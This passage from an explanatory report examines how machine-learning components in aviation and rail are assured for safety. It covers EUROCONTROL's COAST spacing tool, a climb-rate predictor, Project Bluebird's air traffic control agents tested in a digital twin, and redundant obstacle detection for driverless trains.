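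For each aircraft type, engineers record the time gaps that result at the distance minimum in low wind, and note the median, 10th percentile and 1st percentile. If these had hypothetical values of 122, 112 and 105 seconds, then among pairs flying exactly at the FTD, in any wind, at most half could have a gap of less than 122 seconds, at most 10% less than 112, and at most 1% less than 105. These limits control how often a gap falls short but not by how much, so gaps of 104 and 70 seconds count equally against the 1% limit.

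### A prediction and a buffer

COAST starts by predicting how long the following aircraft will take to reach the runway from each of several distances. It has a separate model for each distance, using ElasticNet, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small. Developers choose the function f that minimises the expected squared error

E[(f(x) − y)²],

where x describes the flight and the weather, and y is the value observed. A model trained in this way aims at the average. If the tool spaced aircraft by f alone, roughly half the pairs would be too close.

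The developers therefore train buffer models to predict how much to add. If α is the acceptable error rate, the buffer b(x) targets the 1 − α quantile of the predictor's error, y − f(x), so that

P(f(x) + b(x) < y) ≈ α.

For an acceptable error rate of 2%, the buffer targets the 0.98 quantile. As an invented example, suppose the predictor implies that a 100-second gap needs 4.0 nautical miles. If 98% of similar flights needed at most 0.3 nautical miles more than predicted, the tool would show 4.3 nautical miles.

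De Petris and colleagues reject an error rate of zero because it would need unrealistically large buffers and because controllers add their own margins. The air traffic service provider sets the error rate, α, with the regulator's agreement, and can base it on how often aircraft at the airport already fly too close together.

COAST's buffer models are gradient-boosted trees, like the conflict-prediction models for Zurich. The FTD uses four, one for each of the three time limits and one for the time the leader needs to clear the runway. The buffer varies with x because some aircraft fly the approach more consistently than others. A single buffer would waste runway capacity on the consistent aircraft and be too small for the rest.

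The tool then combines the results:

wake distance = min(D, max(d₅₀, d₁₀, d₁))

FTD = max(R, wake distance, d_runway)

Here D is the traditional distance minimum, R is the minimum separation on radar, and the other terms are the predicted distances with their buffers. Because of D, the wake predictions can shorten the traditional gap but never lengthen it. A prediction that is too long can therefore at most reduce capacity, while one that is too short can shrink the gap until it reaches R or the runway distance. Those two limits address mid-air and runway collisions, but they may leave the follower exposed to the wake. Cappellazzo gives a wake minimum of 5 nautical miles for an A320 behind an A380, whereas the radar minimum can be as low as 2.5. A controller would be unlikely to notice that an FTD of 3.5 was too short, since the right distance changes with the wind. An alert triggered when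 the follower crossed the FTD would use the same incorrect distance.

### Where the model may be used

A buffer can meet its target overall and still miss it badly for some flights. At a hypothetical airport, 10,000 test landings produce 200 errors, an overall rate of 2%. One aircraft type accounts for 500 of the landings and 50 of the errors, so its error rate is 10%, compared with about 1.6% for all other aircraft. A developer who checked only the overall rate would find nothing wrong.

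COAST guards against this with coverage functions, which test the error rate separately in different subsets of flights. For a subset S,

c(S) = 1 if P(f(x) + b(x) < y | x ∈ S) < α, and 0 otherwise.

Developers estimate this probability from flights they did not use for training. Under the conditions EASA describes, both the observed error rate and the upper end of its confidence interval must be below the target, with a small tolerance in each case to avoid too sharp a cut-off.

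Leaving the tolerance aside, the formula for testing without failure requires 149 error-free flights of an aircraft type to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 2%. The type in the example has a 95% chance of producing an error within 29 flights, and less than a one in six million chance of completing 149 without one. Since it makes up 5% of arrivals, the developers need about 3,000 landings to collect 149 of its flights. For a type that makes up one landing in a thousand, they need 149,000. COAST's strictest limit, 1%, roughly doubles the number of flights and landings needed.

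A type can also fail when its true error rate is below the 2% limit. With a true rate of 1.6%, it would complete 149 flights without an error only 9% of the time. With more data the developers can allow a few errors, but 1.6% is so close to 2% that the type would need around 3,000 flights for an even chance of passing. If the tolerance raised the limit to 3%, about 350 would be enough. EASA does not give the size of the tolerance, although it greatly affects how many flights are needed. Subsets can also pass by chance when they should fail. At 95% confidence, about one in twenty subsets whose true rate is exactly at the limit will pass, and COAST tests many subsets.

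For flights without coverage, the tool uses a conservative fallback. It estimates their time to the runway from the average airspeed of the aircraft type in similar headwinds, and adds a buffer from the high end of those found in training. If a type is too rare to have an average, the tool assumes the worst behaviour in its wake category. Even an aircraft type absent from the training data therefore gets a spacing, though a generous one. De Petris and colleagues expect the fallback to reduce capacity only slightly because uncovered pairs are rare. In the invented example, however, almost 10% of pairs would use it if types arrived in random order, because both aircraft in a pair need coverage.

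A decision tree selects between the model and the fallback. It checks the airline and type of each aircraft, then the runway, and then the combination of the two wake categories and the wind. If any check fails, the tool uses the fallback. The tree contains no machine learning, according to Llobet Lopez, so engineers can trace and test it like other software.

This arrangement mostly checks features one at a time, which is its weakness. De Petris and colleagues describe an airline that flies one common, predictable aircraft type and one rare, unpredictable type. The rare type's errors could cause the whole airline to lose coverage, which would waste capacity.

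The opposite mistake, using the model where it is unreliable, would be more dangerous. Suppose an airline and an aircraft type each have 2,000 test flights with 20 errors, a rate of 1%, but 10 of those errors occur in the 50 flights by that airline in that type. Both checks pass, so the tool uses the model for that combination even though it is wrong on one in five of those flights. A coverage function for airline and type together would find the problem, but such narrow subsets need more data. Experts must also choose which combinations to check, and they may miss one.

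### Held-out flights and invented ones

De Petris and colleagues recommend four independent datasets: one for the predictor, one for the buffers, one for the coverage functions and the fallback, and one for the final verification. When data are scarce, the predictor and the buffers can share a dataset, as they now do in the arrival and departure tools. A predictor usually makes smaller errors on its training flights than on new ones, so buffers trained on those flights may be too small. The coverage functions should then reject more flights, which protects safety but loses some of the benefit.

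Final verification has two levels. At the local level, the developers run the whole chain on held-out flights from the airport and check the FTD and the ITD, both overall and by type of aircraft pair and wind. They use the breakdown to find rare situations in which the chain always fails, even though common situations keep the average failure rate low.

At the generic level, the developers emulate inputs, including very rare events, from operational experience and local statistics. No aircraft flew these approaches, so the developers have no observed outcomes from which to measure an error rate. They instead compare COAST with a simple analytical model that uses only aircraft type and wind, with settings derived from separate data. COAST should give smaller buffers in common situations, where it has learned more, and larger ones in rare situations. The developers also check that the results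 stay stable when the training data change slightly, when one or most inputs lie at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD), and when an input takes a value that never occurred in training.

This comparison can expose an absurd spacing, but it can miss an error that both models share. The standard for agreement is also incomplete. EASA's version requires the results to be "in line" with those of the physical model and includes the note "the real criteria should be defined here".

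### Results for arrivals, departures and wakes

De Petris and colleagues report that a spacing tool with COAST can raise arrival throughput on runways at major airports in peak hours by up to 5% in low wind, and by more in strong wind. At an average gap of 100 seconds, a runway receives 36 aircraft an hour, so a 5% gain would add almost two and shorten the gap to about 95 seconds. The figure covers the spacing tool and its models together, so it does not show how much machine learning contributes. De Petris and colleagues do not name the airport that supplied the data.

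*Machine Learning Supporting Enhanced Optimized Spacing Delivery between Consecutive Departing Aircraft* describes a departure tool that shows the tower controller a countdown to the next take-off clearance. Four models predict how long and how far the aircraft rolls along the runway, how quickly it climbs, and how its airspeed changes. A buffer model accounts for the combined uncertainty of these predictions and the variability of the wind. The data came from Zurich. Cappellazzo puts the gain in departures from such a countdown at 10% or more, but does not give separate figures for the machine-learning version and the earlier version, which uses analytical models.

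The wake application reduces the separation minimum itself when conditions allow. Its developers used field data from Paris Charles de Gaulle, including lidar (laser radar) measurements of wakes. One model predicts when both of an aircraft's wakes will have drifted a set distance from the runway centreline, and another predicts when both will have weakened below a set intensity. The tool uses the shorter of the two times, since either condition is enough. If it cannot rely on the models, it leaves the traditional minimum in place.

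This application also has a weaker form of coverage. A "support" model checks whether the training data contained enough flights in similar winds, whereas COAST's coverage functions measure the error rate. An aircraft type can have plenty of data and still have a high error rate, like the one with 500 landings and 50 errors. De Petris and colleagues give no throughput figure for the departure or wake application, and had tested both only on held-out local data.

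### Approval at each airport

EASA places the FTD at Level 1A because controllers already received a required separation before COAST. It places the ITD at Level 1B because the ITD is new. Controllers are not trained to work out an ITD themselves and must rely on the tool, but they can choose a different spacing as long as they respect the FTD. The expected assurance level is SWAL 3, which is within the range EASA will initially accept, but the local authority must agree to it.

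Approval involves several organisations. EUROCONTROL supplies the trained models and a generic safety assessment. An equipment maker builds the models into its spacing tool. The tool then needs certification, or a formal declaration or statement of compliance. The air traffic service provider carries out a local safety assessment and obtains approval for the complete system.

COAST's operational status is unclear. Cappellazzo lists Heathrow, Amsterdam and Gatwick as using time-based separation, but at least two of these airports use Intelligent Approach, a product of the British air traffic provider NATS and the technology company Leidos, rather than COAST. Heathrow has had it since 2015, according to CANSO's *NATS delivers on-time boost and carbon cuts with world-first at Heathrow* (2025). Amsterdam introduced it in January 2023, according to NATS's *The smoothest transition of my career*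 (2023).

Cappellazzo, De Petris and colleagues, and EASA do not name any airport that uses COAST's models in operation or any authority that has approved them. Cappellazzo includes Vienna among the airports that are interested in time-based separation or planning it, but EUROCONTROL's June 2026 report on Austria lists the work there as 0% complete, with introduction planned for the third quarter of 2028.

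Every airport needs its own models. Cramet (2024), in *AI for the Aviation Network*, describes COAST as a service that builds these models from the airport's flight and weather history, and says that retraining at each airport "remains a constraint". The coverage functions and local tests must also be repeated, because an aircraft type that behaves predictably at one airport may not at another.

De Petris and colleagues leave implementation in an operational tool, live monitoring, and online learning (updating the models while they are in service) outside their framework. EASA expects the equipment maker to add a way to record operational data. The coverage functions describe past flights, so if an airline changed the approach speed of a familiar aircraft type, the tool would keep using its existing model for that type until somebody measured the error rate again. Neither De Petris and colleagues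 nor EASA's account of COAST sets an interval for repeating that measurement.

### A climb-rate predictor with less evidence

EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, which processes flight plans and balances traffic against capacity across Europe, has explored using a neural network to estimate climb and descent rates. Its software needs these rates to predict where each flight will be and when. The existing method takes them from BADA, a database of aircraft performance, whereas the proposed network learns them from past flights. EASA reports a dataset of roughly 370 million samples, and average improvements of 4.6 to 6.1% when EUROCONTROL replayed three days of traffic from 2020.

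*Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) presents a draft safety support case for this component. This is narrower than a safety case because the Network Manager does not separate aircraft itself. It has to show that its services will behave as specified, not that the resulting air traffic control is safe. The component is at SWAL 4, one level less demanding than COAST's.

In Krastev, the review team first considered the effects of wrong, missing and late predictions, which ranged from incorrect data about a few flights to the complete loss of a service. It derived 18 requirements from this work and an analysis of normal operation. The most important are that the surrounding software must check each prediction against set criteria and have an alternative to fall back on, such as BADA.

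This check is a runtime monitor, which a developer could use alongside COAST's coverage functions. It examines each prediction, so it can reject an impossible climb rate but not one that is plausible and wrong. A coverage function can prevent some of those plausible errors by excluding a whole aircraft type whose predictions are often wrong, but it cannot stop a single bizarre prediction for a type that has not been excluded.

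Krastev requires the predictions to improve on BADA "in general" but sets no numerical target for accuracy, because unknown factors such as take-off weight and controllers' instructions make a credible estimate impossible before an operational trial. That is a fair reason not to promise a particular gain, but the developers could still set a maximum error for each aircraft type. Without one, average accuracy could improve while predictions for some types got worse. In its later account, EASA adds that the component's robustness, for example to an unknown airport or aircraft type, "remains to be investigated".

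The case does not yet include evidence that the 18 requirements have been met, because Krastev leaves that step until the Network Manager decides to put the component into service. Krastev also assumes that the network cannot give consecutive wrong predictions for different flights, reasoning that testing would reveal such a fault and the developers would correct it. But a network that has learned one aircraft type badly may be wrong every time that type flies, and a test that reports only the average error could miss the fault.

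## Air traffic control agents tested in a simulated UK airspace

The agents in Project Bluebird choose instructions for aircraft, telling them when to turn, climb, descend or change speed, whereas COAST and the climb-rate predictor produce estimates for controllers or other software to use. All the aircraft are simulated. The project is a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. NATS's *Project Bluebird* reports a team of more than 40 experts.

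Decisions are harder to check than predictions. Developers can compare a predicted time or distance with a recorded flight, but if an agent turns an aircraft left where the controller turned it right, the recording does not show what would have happened next. The developers have therefore built a simulator of the London Area Control Centre's high-altitude airspace, in which traffic responds to the agent's instructions. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes this simulator, called a digital twin because it reproduces a real system from that system's own data. Most of the evidence about the agents comes from the twin, so its errors can lead to wrong conclusions about them.

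### Where the machine learning is

The team has developed five mature agents, using methods that range from written rules to reinforcement learning. Instructors have examined two of them, Hawk and Falcon, neither of which is a machine-learning component. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon represents each flight as a series of waypoints and altitudes, and uses an evolutionary search to find safe and efficient plans. The results for these two agents show how an examiner might test a learned agent, but not how well one would perform.

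The twin does contain machine learning. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and can replay them exactly. Inside a sector that an agent controls, it has to predict how each aircraft will respond. It starts from the equations in BADA, the aircraft performance database, and replaces some of the fixed values with curves learned from past flights. For a descending aircraft at altitude h, the drag is

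D(h) = μ(h) + Σ αᵢ · φᵢ(h).

Here μ is the average curve for that aircraft type, the φᵢ are typical patterns of deviation from it, and the weights αᵢ set how much of each pattern a flight has. Airspeed has a similar formula. The twin draws new weights at random for each flight, so two aircraft of the same type descend differently, as they do in reality. When all the weights are zero, the twin predicts the average flight.

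### Eleven claims about a simulator

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance case for the twin. It has the structure of a safety case, but its top claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", which are to train and test agents. Accuracy is how closely the twin's output matches recorded data, and fidelity is how completely and realistically the twin represents the airspace. Four arguments, containing eleven main claims, support the top claim.

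| Argument about | Main claims | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The data | They are relevant and complete; they are free of serious errors | Gaps between radar positions, duplicated flight labels |
| The virtual airspace | It represents the real data; it replays flights accurately; it generates realistic new scenarios | Software tests, differences between replay and radar |
| Predicted flight paths | They match the training college's simulator; the average prediction is accurate; the spread is realistic | Errors measured against recorded flights |
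| The link to the agents | Messages arrive intact and on time; the twin can measure performance; agents can explain their plans | Response within one six-second radar update, review by controllers |

Each argument relies on the ones above it. For example, the records sometimes label an instruction to "descend when ready" as "descend now". Even a perfect predictor would then start the descent too early, so the team measures the real delay from radar data and corrects the label.

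The team divides the claims about flight paths further by phase of flight and aircraft type because, as with COAST, a good average can hide one badly modelled type. Under each claim, the team records the evidence needed, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for choosing it.

One important assumption concerns large language models, such as GPT-5, which the twin can use to write new traffic scenarios. Once the team let it correct its errors, GPT-5 met every benchmark for scenarios in which no aircraft interact. But Keane and colleagues assume that others have adequately documented and verified the model's training, and they note that EASA's guidance does not yet cover this kind of use.

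They also say they do not yet claim to have assured the twin. The case sets out the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet. It leaves out safety because nobody uses the twin operationally.

### Measured errors

Pepper and colleagues give the most detail on the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in this airspace, during descent, the hardest phase of flight to model. For one week of traffic in July 2019, the twin's average prediction was wrong by 16.8 knots in airspeed, compared with 23.0 for BADA, and by 566 feet per minute in rate of descent, compared with 1,009. The twin's errors were therefore 27% and 44% smaller than BADA's.

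Keane and colleagues require the twin to at least beat BADA, but doing so does not show that it is good enough. An error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put the simulated aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its true altitude, and 1,000 feet is the full vertical separation between aircraft. The test week also falls within July to September 2019, the period the training data came from. If the model trained on flights from that week, the reported errors are lower than they would be on unseen flights.

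To check the spread of behaviour, the team compared simulated descents with real ones held out of training. The share of flights that had finished descending by any given time differed between the two sets by at most 15.8 percentage points. Matching the two distributions of descent time would require shifting the times by an average of 31.8 seconds. The corresponding shifts were 2.7 to 4.5 knots for airspeed and 180 to 187 feet per minute for rate of descent.

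Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these figures. BADA cannot provide one because it predicts only a single path, so they judge the model by whether the distributions look alike and whether it is improving. This approach is reasonable for research, but it gives an assessor no grounds for rejecting the twin. The most dangerous flights are also likely to be unusual, such as an aircraft that descends far more slowly than expected. Keane and colleagues accept that operational use would require stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes, and measures of extreme errors instead of averages.

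For the examinations, the twin uses a different predictor, which copies the simulator at NATS's training college and has no random variation. The learned model therefore does not affect the examination results. Carvell and colleagues checked the copy by replaying instructions that trainees had given in the three examination exercises. Errors averaged 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, and 92% to 100% of aircraft stayed within them. The team checked the other aircraft by hand to make sure their errors had not created or removed a conflict.

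These limits are half the required separation, so a safe pass could become a collision if two aircraft were each displaced by 2.5 nautical miles towards the other. The average errors are only about a tenth of the horizontal limit, so this is unlikely in the exercises.

The twin has larger omissions when it simulates real airspace. It does not yet support holding patterns or conditional instructions, and it treats an instruction to fly "at least this speed" as "exactly this speed". The team removes emergency, military and police flights from the data, and has to set up emergencies by hand. A good record in ordinary simulated traffic is therefore no evidence that an agent can handle a radio failure or a cabin decompression.

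Keane and colleagues assume for now that the twin can be assured separately from the agents, but they leave the question open and warn that the two together might behave in ways that neither does alone. One reason to expect this is that the twin's errors were measured on traffic that people controlled. An agent may steer aircraft into situations that people avoid, where nobody has measured the twin's accuracy. An agent that searches for the most efficient plan may even favour plans that look efficient only because the twin is wrong.

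The risk is greater for Mallard, a rules-based agent that Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) present in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*. Mallard simulates each plan in the twin before acting on it. These simulations include variations in wind and pilot response, and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends the conflicting aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a controller. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the twin would carry over into Mallard's decisions. If the team examined Mallard in the same twin, an error that made a bad plan look safe to Mallard could also mislead the examiner.

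### The controllers' examination

NATS trainees begin with a five-month course in which they control traffic in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for AI agents with the help of controllers and instructors. The agents can practise on about 30 exercises, but the team holds back the examination exercises, as the training college does with trainees.

An agent controls traffic in three thirty-minute runs while an instructor watches. The instructor grades it on safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination, using a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". Coordination here means delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed. A certified assessor then reads the instructors' reports and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all of them to pass. The assessor looks for repeated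 mistakes and poor technique, and there is no fixed number of errors that means failure.

To find out whether instructors agree with each other, the team asked at least seven of them to score the same 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. This agreement was far better than chance and as strong for agents as for trainees, but two instructors could still grade the same run differently.

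| Agent and trial | Rated satisfactory | Rated unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Neither agent has passed. Both failed on safety even though the assessors' comments record no loss of separation for either, so a program that only counted such losses would have given both a perfect score. Controllers must not only keep aircraft apart but also ensure separation, which means giving instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. For example, a controller should clear a climbing aircraft only to 1,000 feet below crossing traffic until the two have passed. Otherwise a radio failure at the wrong moment could lead to a collision. The assessor found several situations in which Falcon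 had not ensured separation. For Hawk, the comments list six such failures and one unsafe instruction.

The developers used the comments to improve Hawk, which missed agreed exit altitudes three times in January and never in August. According to the project's account, published by CANSO, one agent's poor result in the first trials was due to a lack of processing power rather than its logic. The result still counts against the agent, because a controller has to decide in time.

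Hawk's improvement may look larger than it is. Carvell and colleagues describe three examination exercises. If the August test used the same three, the developers had already revised Hawk in response to its mistakes on them. Keane and colleagues count twelve versions of the assessment, so the team could test Hawk on an unseen one. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the exercises are proprietary, although Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* provides an open-source twin.

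### Would a pass mean that an agent is safe?

If Hawk had passed, three runs without a failure would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate was below 63% per run. The same arithmetic applies to a trainee, but the college learns much more from a trainee's pass because examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who separates aircraft correctly in three exercises probably understands why it matters, and would probably also notice a radar position that made no sense and ask for help when confused. The examination doesn't need to test abilities that every human candidate has, but an agent may lack them and still do well on everything the examination tests.

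The machine version tests even less, leaving out communication and human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from mistakes. Agents send instructions through a software interface, so they never have to notice when a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly. The team also excluded negotiating with neighbouring sectors to resolve a conflict, and handling aircraft without working transponders.

Even for a person, passing is only a step towards advanced training. Controllers must later qualify on each sector they work, and in the UK they must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two UK operations rooms for *Trust & Air Traffic Control* and found that controllers treat a colleague's qualification as a baseline. They are more cautious with a newly qualified colleague and adjust as they gain experience of working with that person.

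Developers can test an agent in ways that would be impossible with a trainee. The twin runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so a thousand copies could complete the 300 million hours needed for the SIL 4 test in about eight months. But this would give the failure rate in the twin, which would apply to real airspace only as far as the twin had been shown to be accurate. Counting failures automatically would also require a way to recognise unensured separation, which the project is trying to measure.

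Carvell and colleagues do not directly answer the objection about shared human abilities. They offer the examination as a more realistic measure of progress than the simplified tasks common in research, and call adapting human factors to machines a "critical part of future work". Pepper and colleagues add that live use would require substantial further validation. The examination is worthwhile as a measure of progress, but failing it is much stronger evidence about an agent's readiness than passing it.

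*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports later sessions in which controllers commented while watching Hawk and Falcon at work, with displays of the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant. The controllers thought Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots, and they could not see why it kept steering a different aircraft that could have resumed its own route. Falcon also showed its full plans, which they found useful but "a lot to interpret". They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and they trusted an agent less when it repeated a mistake.

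### Use today

The agents are research prototypes and have no approved operational use. Keane and colleagues place them between EASA's Levels 2 and 3, but Procter and Rouncefield describe the details of any deployment as "unspecified". They suggest that an agent might control a sector under a controller's supervision, or recommend instructions that the controller accepts or rejects. Supervision could erode the skills that a controller needs to step in. NATS already uses an adapted version of the twin, without the agents, to assess people applying to become controllers.

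The project also plans live trials in "shadow mode", according to the magazine *Aerospace America*. An agent would instruct digital copies of the aircraft that real controllers were handling at the same time, and the team would compare the agent's performance with the controllers'. This would test the agent on current traffic without endangering anyone. But once the agent and the controller gave different instructions, the team would have to rely on the digital twin to predict the results of the agent's instructions, because the real aircraft would be following the controller's.

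## Obstacle and track detection for driverless trains

A driverless train on a main line must detect people, vehicles and fallen trees with its own cameras and other sensors. Metros have run without drivers for decades because barriers and platform doors keep obstacles off their tracks. Main lines are open to their surroundings, and according to *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023), fencing them off is not economically justifiable.

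Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* explains that railways grade automation from GoA 0, which is manual driving, to GoA 4. At GoA 2 the train drives itself between stops, but a driver stays in the cab. At GoA 3 an attendant operates the doors and can take over the driving, and at GoA 4 no driving staff are on board. GoA 3 and GoA 4 therefore need equipment that monitors the line on open track. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) states that traditional automation cannot do this monitoring on its own. Developers train neural networks on examples because nobody can specify what a person looks like in terms of pixels.

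Driverless trains cannot simply use a detector built for cars. Trains need to detect obstacles at different distances than cars do and have to know which track an obstacle is on, as Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 390 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and almost 1,000 metres from 160 km/h. Objects look very small at such distances. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) describes a quick check in which a detector trained on an open railway dataset produced no valid detection on images taken 400 metres from green signals in the UK. This is unsurprising because the dataset concentrates on obstacles and tracks rather than distant signals, but a person at that range would also cover only a few pixels.

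### What the railway standards allow

Under EU Regulation 402/2013, a developer can justify a risk by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025, *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*).

Three European standards would normally guide the developer. EN 50126 defines the overall process for showing that a railway system is reliable and safe, EN 50129 covers the safety case, and EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128, covers software. Zeller and Schnitzer report that only EN 50716 discusses AI, and that its Annex C describes the challenges in abstract terms. The standards therefore do not explain how to specify a dataset, train a network or verify the result.

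The remaining options are comparison with a reference system, most obviously the human driver, and explicit risk estimation. Either way, the developer needs a safety case, and the German project safe.trAIn tried to work out what a safety case for a learned detector should contain.

### The safe.trAIn regional train

The project ran for three years and finished in April 2025, according to CSSE's *SafeTrAIn Project Finalized* (2025). It focused on a GoA 4 regional train on open track. The partners developed the train as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field, according to the German standards body DIN. They explored redundant architectures, according to a project presentation, safe.trAIn (2025). The system has many parts, several of them neural networks. One network finds the track, and a function finds obstacles.

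Zeller and Schnitzer base their safety argument for the obstacle detector on a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", weaknesses specific to AI that could make a system less safe. The list includes inaccurate labels, overfitting and a badly specified operational design domain. They do not give a tolerable failure rate per hour, and instead consider the detector safe enough if its developers can show that they have sufficiently dealt with every concern. This conclusion depends on the list being complete, and they acknowledge that such lists are not presented as complete.

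*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes how to get from a safety concern to evidence. Developers first divide the concern into system-specific goals. For each goal, they write a requirement that can be verified with a yes-or-no answer. They then choose a measure, such as a metric or a review, and apply it at the right stage of development. If the requirement is not met, they correct the problem and measure again.

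A track detector takes a camera image and gives each pixel the value 1 if it shows track and 0 if it does not. One concern is synthetic data. Dangerous scenes are rare on railways, so developers simulate them, alter real images or use generative models. If the detector responds differently to artificial images and real ones, its test results will be misleading.

The first goal is that the detector should perform about equally well on both kinds of data. The corresponding requirement is

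|PI(D_real) − PI(D_synth)| ≤ ε,

where PI is a performance score, D_real and D_synth are the two datasets, and ε is a limit that safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts agree in advance. For the score, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest mean intersection over union. This divides the number of pixels that both the detector and the label mark as track by the number that either of them marks. If the label marks 1,000 pixels, and the detector marks 900 of those and 100 others, the score is 900/1,100, or 0.82. The developers run the detector on both datasets, and the difference between the scores is the evidence.

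Schnitzer and colleagues consider this insufficient because the result depends heavily on which datasets the developers compare. They add a second goal, that the network should process real and synthetic images similarly. To test this, developers record how strongly the network's internal units respond to each dataset and check that the two distributions of responses differ by less than another agreed limit.

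Both requirements have gaps. A detector that scored 0.5 on both real and synthetic images would satisfy the first, so the developers also need a minimum score. The score also gives little weight to distant track. On a straight, level line, the image area of the track beyond a given distance is inversely proportional to the square of that distance. If the nearest visible track is 10 metres away, everything beyond 200 metres accounts for only 1/400 of the track pixels. A detector that missed all of it would still score 0.9975, although the train might need 390 metres to stop. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, warn against relying on averages for this reason. Separate scores for different distances would expose this particular failure.

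Schnitzer and colleagues leave the limits as symbols and do not claim that these metrics are enough. The project also did not get as far as satisfying them. Zeller and Schnitzer report that safe.trAIn could not show that synthetic data was an adequate substitute for real data, and that they know of no publication that has. This also weakens the evidence from the virtual test field.

Three other concerns remained open. The developers lacked methods to identify unusual situations at the edges of the ODD and to detect inputs unlike those in training. They did not address the uncertainty of the network's outputs. Methods for detecting data drift existed, but nobody had applied them to this train. Zeller and Schnitzer consider most of the remaining concerns manageable with existing methods, such as robustness tests, reviews and label checks. They set aside the concern that the meaning of "obstacle"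 might change over time, because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. However, the things people ride and carry do change, and a network trained before electric scooters became common might have trouble with someone pushing one across the track.

Germany's TÜV inspection bodies prepared a "conceptual assessment" at the end of the project, according to Fraunhofer IKS. The assessment covered a safety concept, so it is not an approval of a train or a detector.

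### Six channels instead of one

Another approach is to accept that nobody can prove the network correct and to add other components that limit the harm it can do. Gleirscher and colleagues use redundancy in a design for freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They estimate the risk explicitly and aim for fewer than one missed obstacle in 10 million hours, which corresponds to SIL 3. They consider this strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

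Each module in the design has two channels with separate cameras and processors. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. The module reports an obstacle if either channel finds one. The train has three modules and brakes unless all three report that the track is clear, so it fails to brake only if all six channels miss the obstacle.

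Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the misses are independent. A module then misses 0.04², or 0.0016, and all three miss together with a probability of 0.0016³. They also assume that the system encounters an obstacle or a degraded image twice a day, which gives

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ missed obstacles per hour.

This is almost 300 times better than the target. For a single module, the same method gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, roughly twice the 6 × 10⁻⁵ that Gleirscher and colleagues report. Both figures are far too high for SIL 3.

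The result depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. At two encounters a day, the target allows the whole system to miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million. If two in a million were invisible to all six channels, perhaps because they were dark objects at night, the design would not meet the target, even if the channels rarely made other mistakes together. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the cameras to recognise fog and snow and stop the train. To check for other shared weaknesses, they propose comparing the pixels that two channels relied on and testing statistically whether the patterns are related. But two channels can rely on different pixels of the same dim figure and both miss it. Counting joint misses directly would give better evidence, though it would need a very large number of obstacles.

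They also propose a search for types of obstacle that the network does not recognise. Testers draw images at random from a large database until every known type has appeared, and continue until an unknown type would almost certainly have appeared too. The search can find only obstacles that somebody has photographed and added to the database.

Under EN 50129, redundancy counts as protection against random hardware faults, but not against errors in design or training. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which allows for residual errors from machine learning.

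The model includes only situations with an obstacle or a degraded image, so it cannot show how often the train would brake on a clear track. Any of the six channels can stop the train. If each one gave a false alarm every 600 hours, independently of the others, the train would make an unnecessary stop about every 100 hours.

### Checking what the network reports

The German project KI-LOK placed different safeguards around a neural network that reads signals in a shunting yard. In earlier work, the researchers wrote a formal mathematical model of the yard's signals, points, obstacles and trains. They used the B method, a technique for specifying software and proving it correct, to verify that the steering system was safe as long as the perception system made no mistakes. They then added made-up error rates to estimate how often mistakes would lead to danger. In *Using Formal Models, Safety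 Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues replaced those rates with the output of a real neural network. The yard model contains obstacles, but the experiments tested only signals.

The first safeguard is a safety shield, a set of rules that blocks unsafe actions. The shield has a map of the signals. It stops the train if the network finds no signal where the map shows one, and it ignores any signals the network reports elsewhere.

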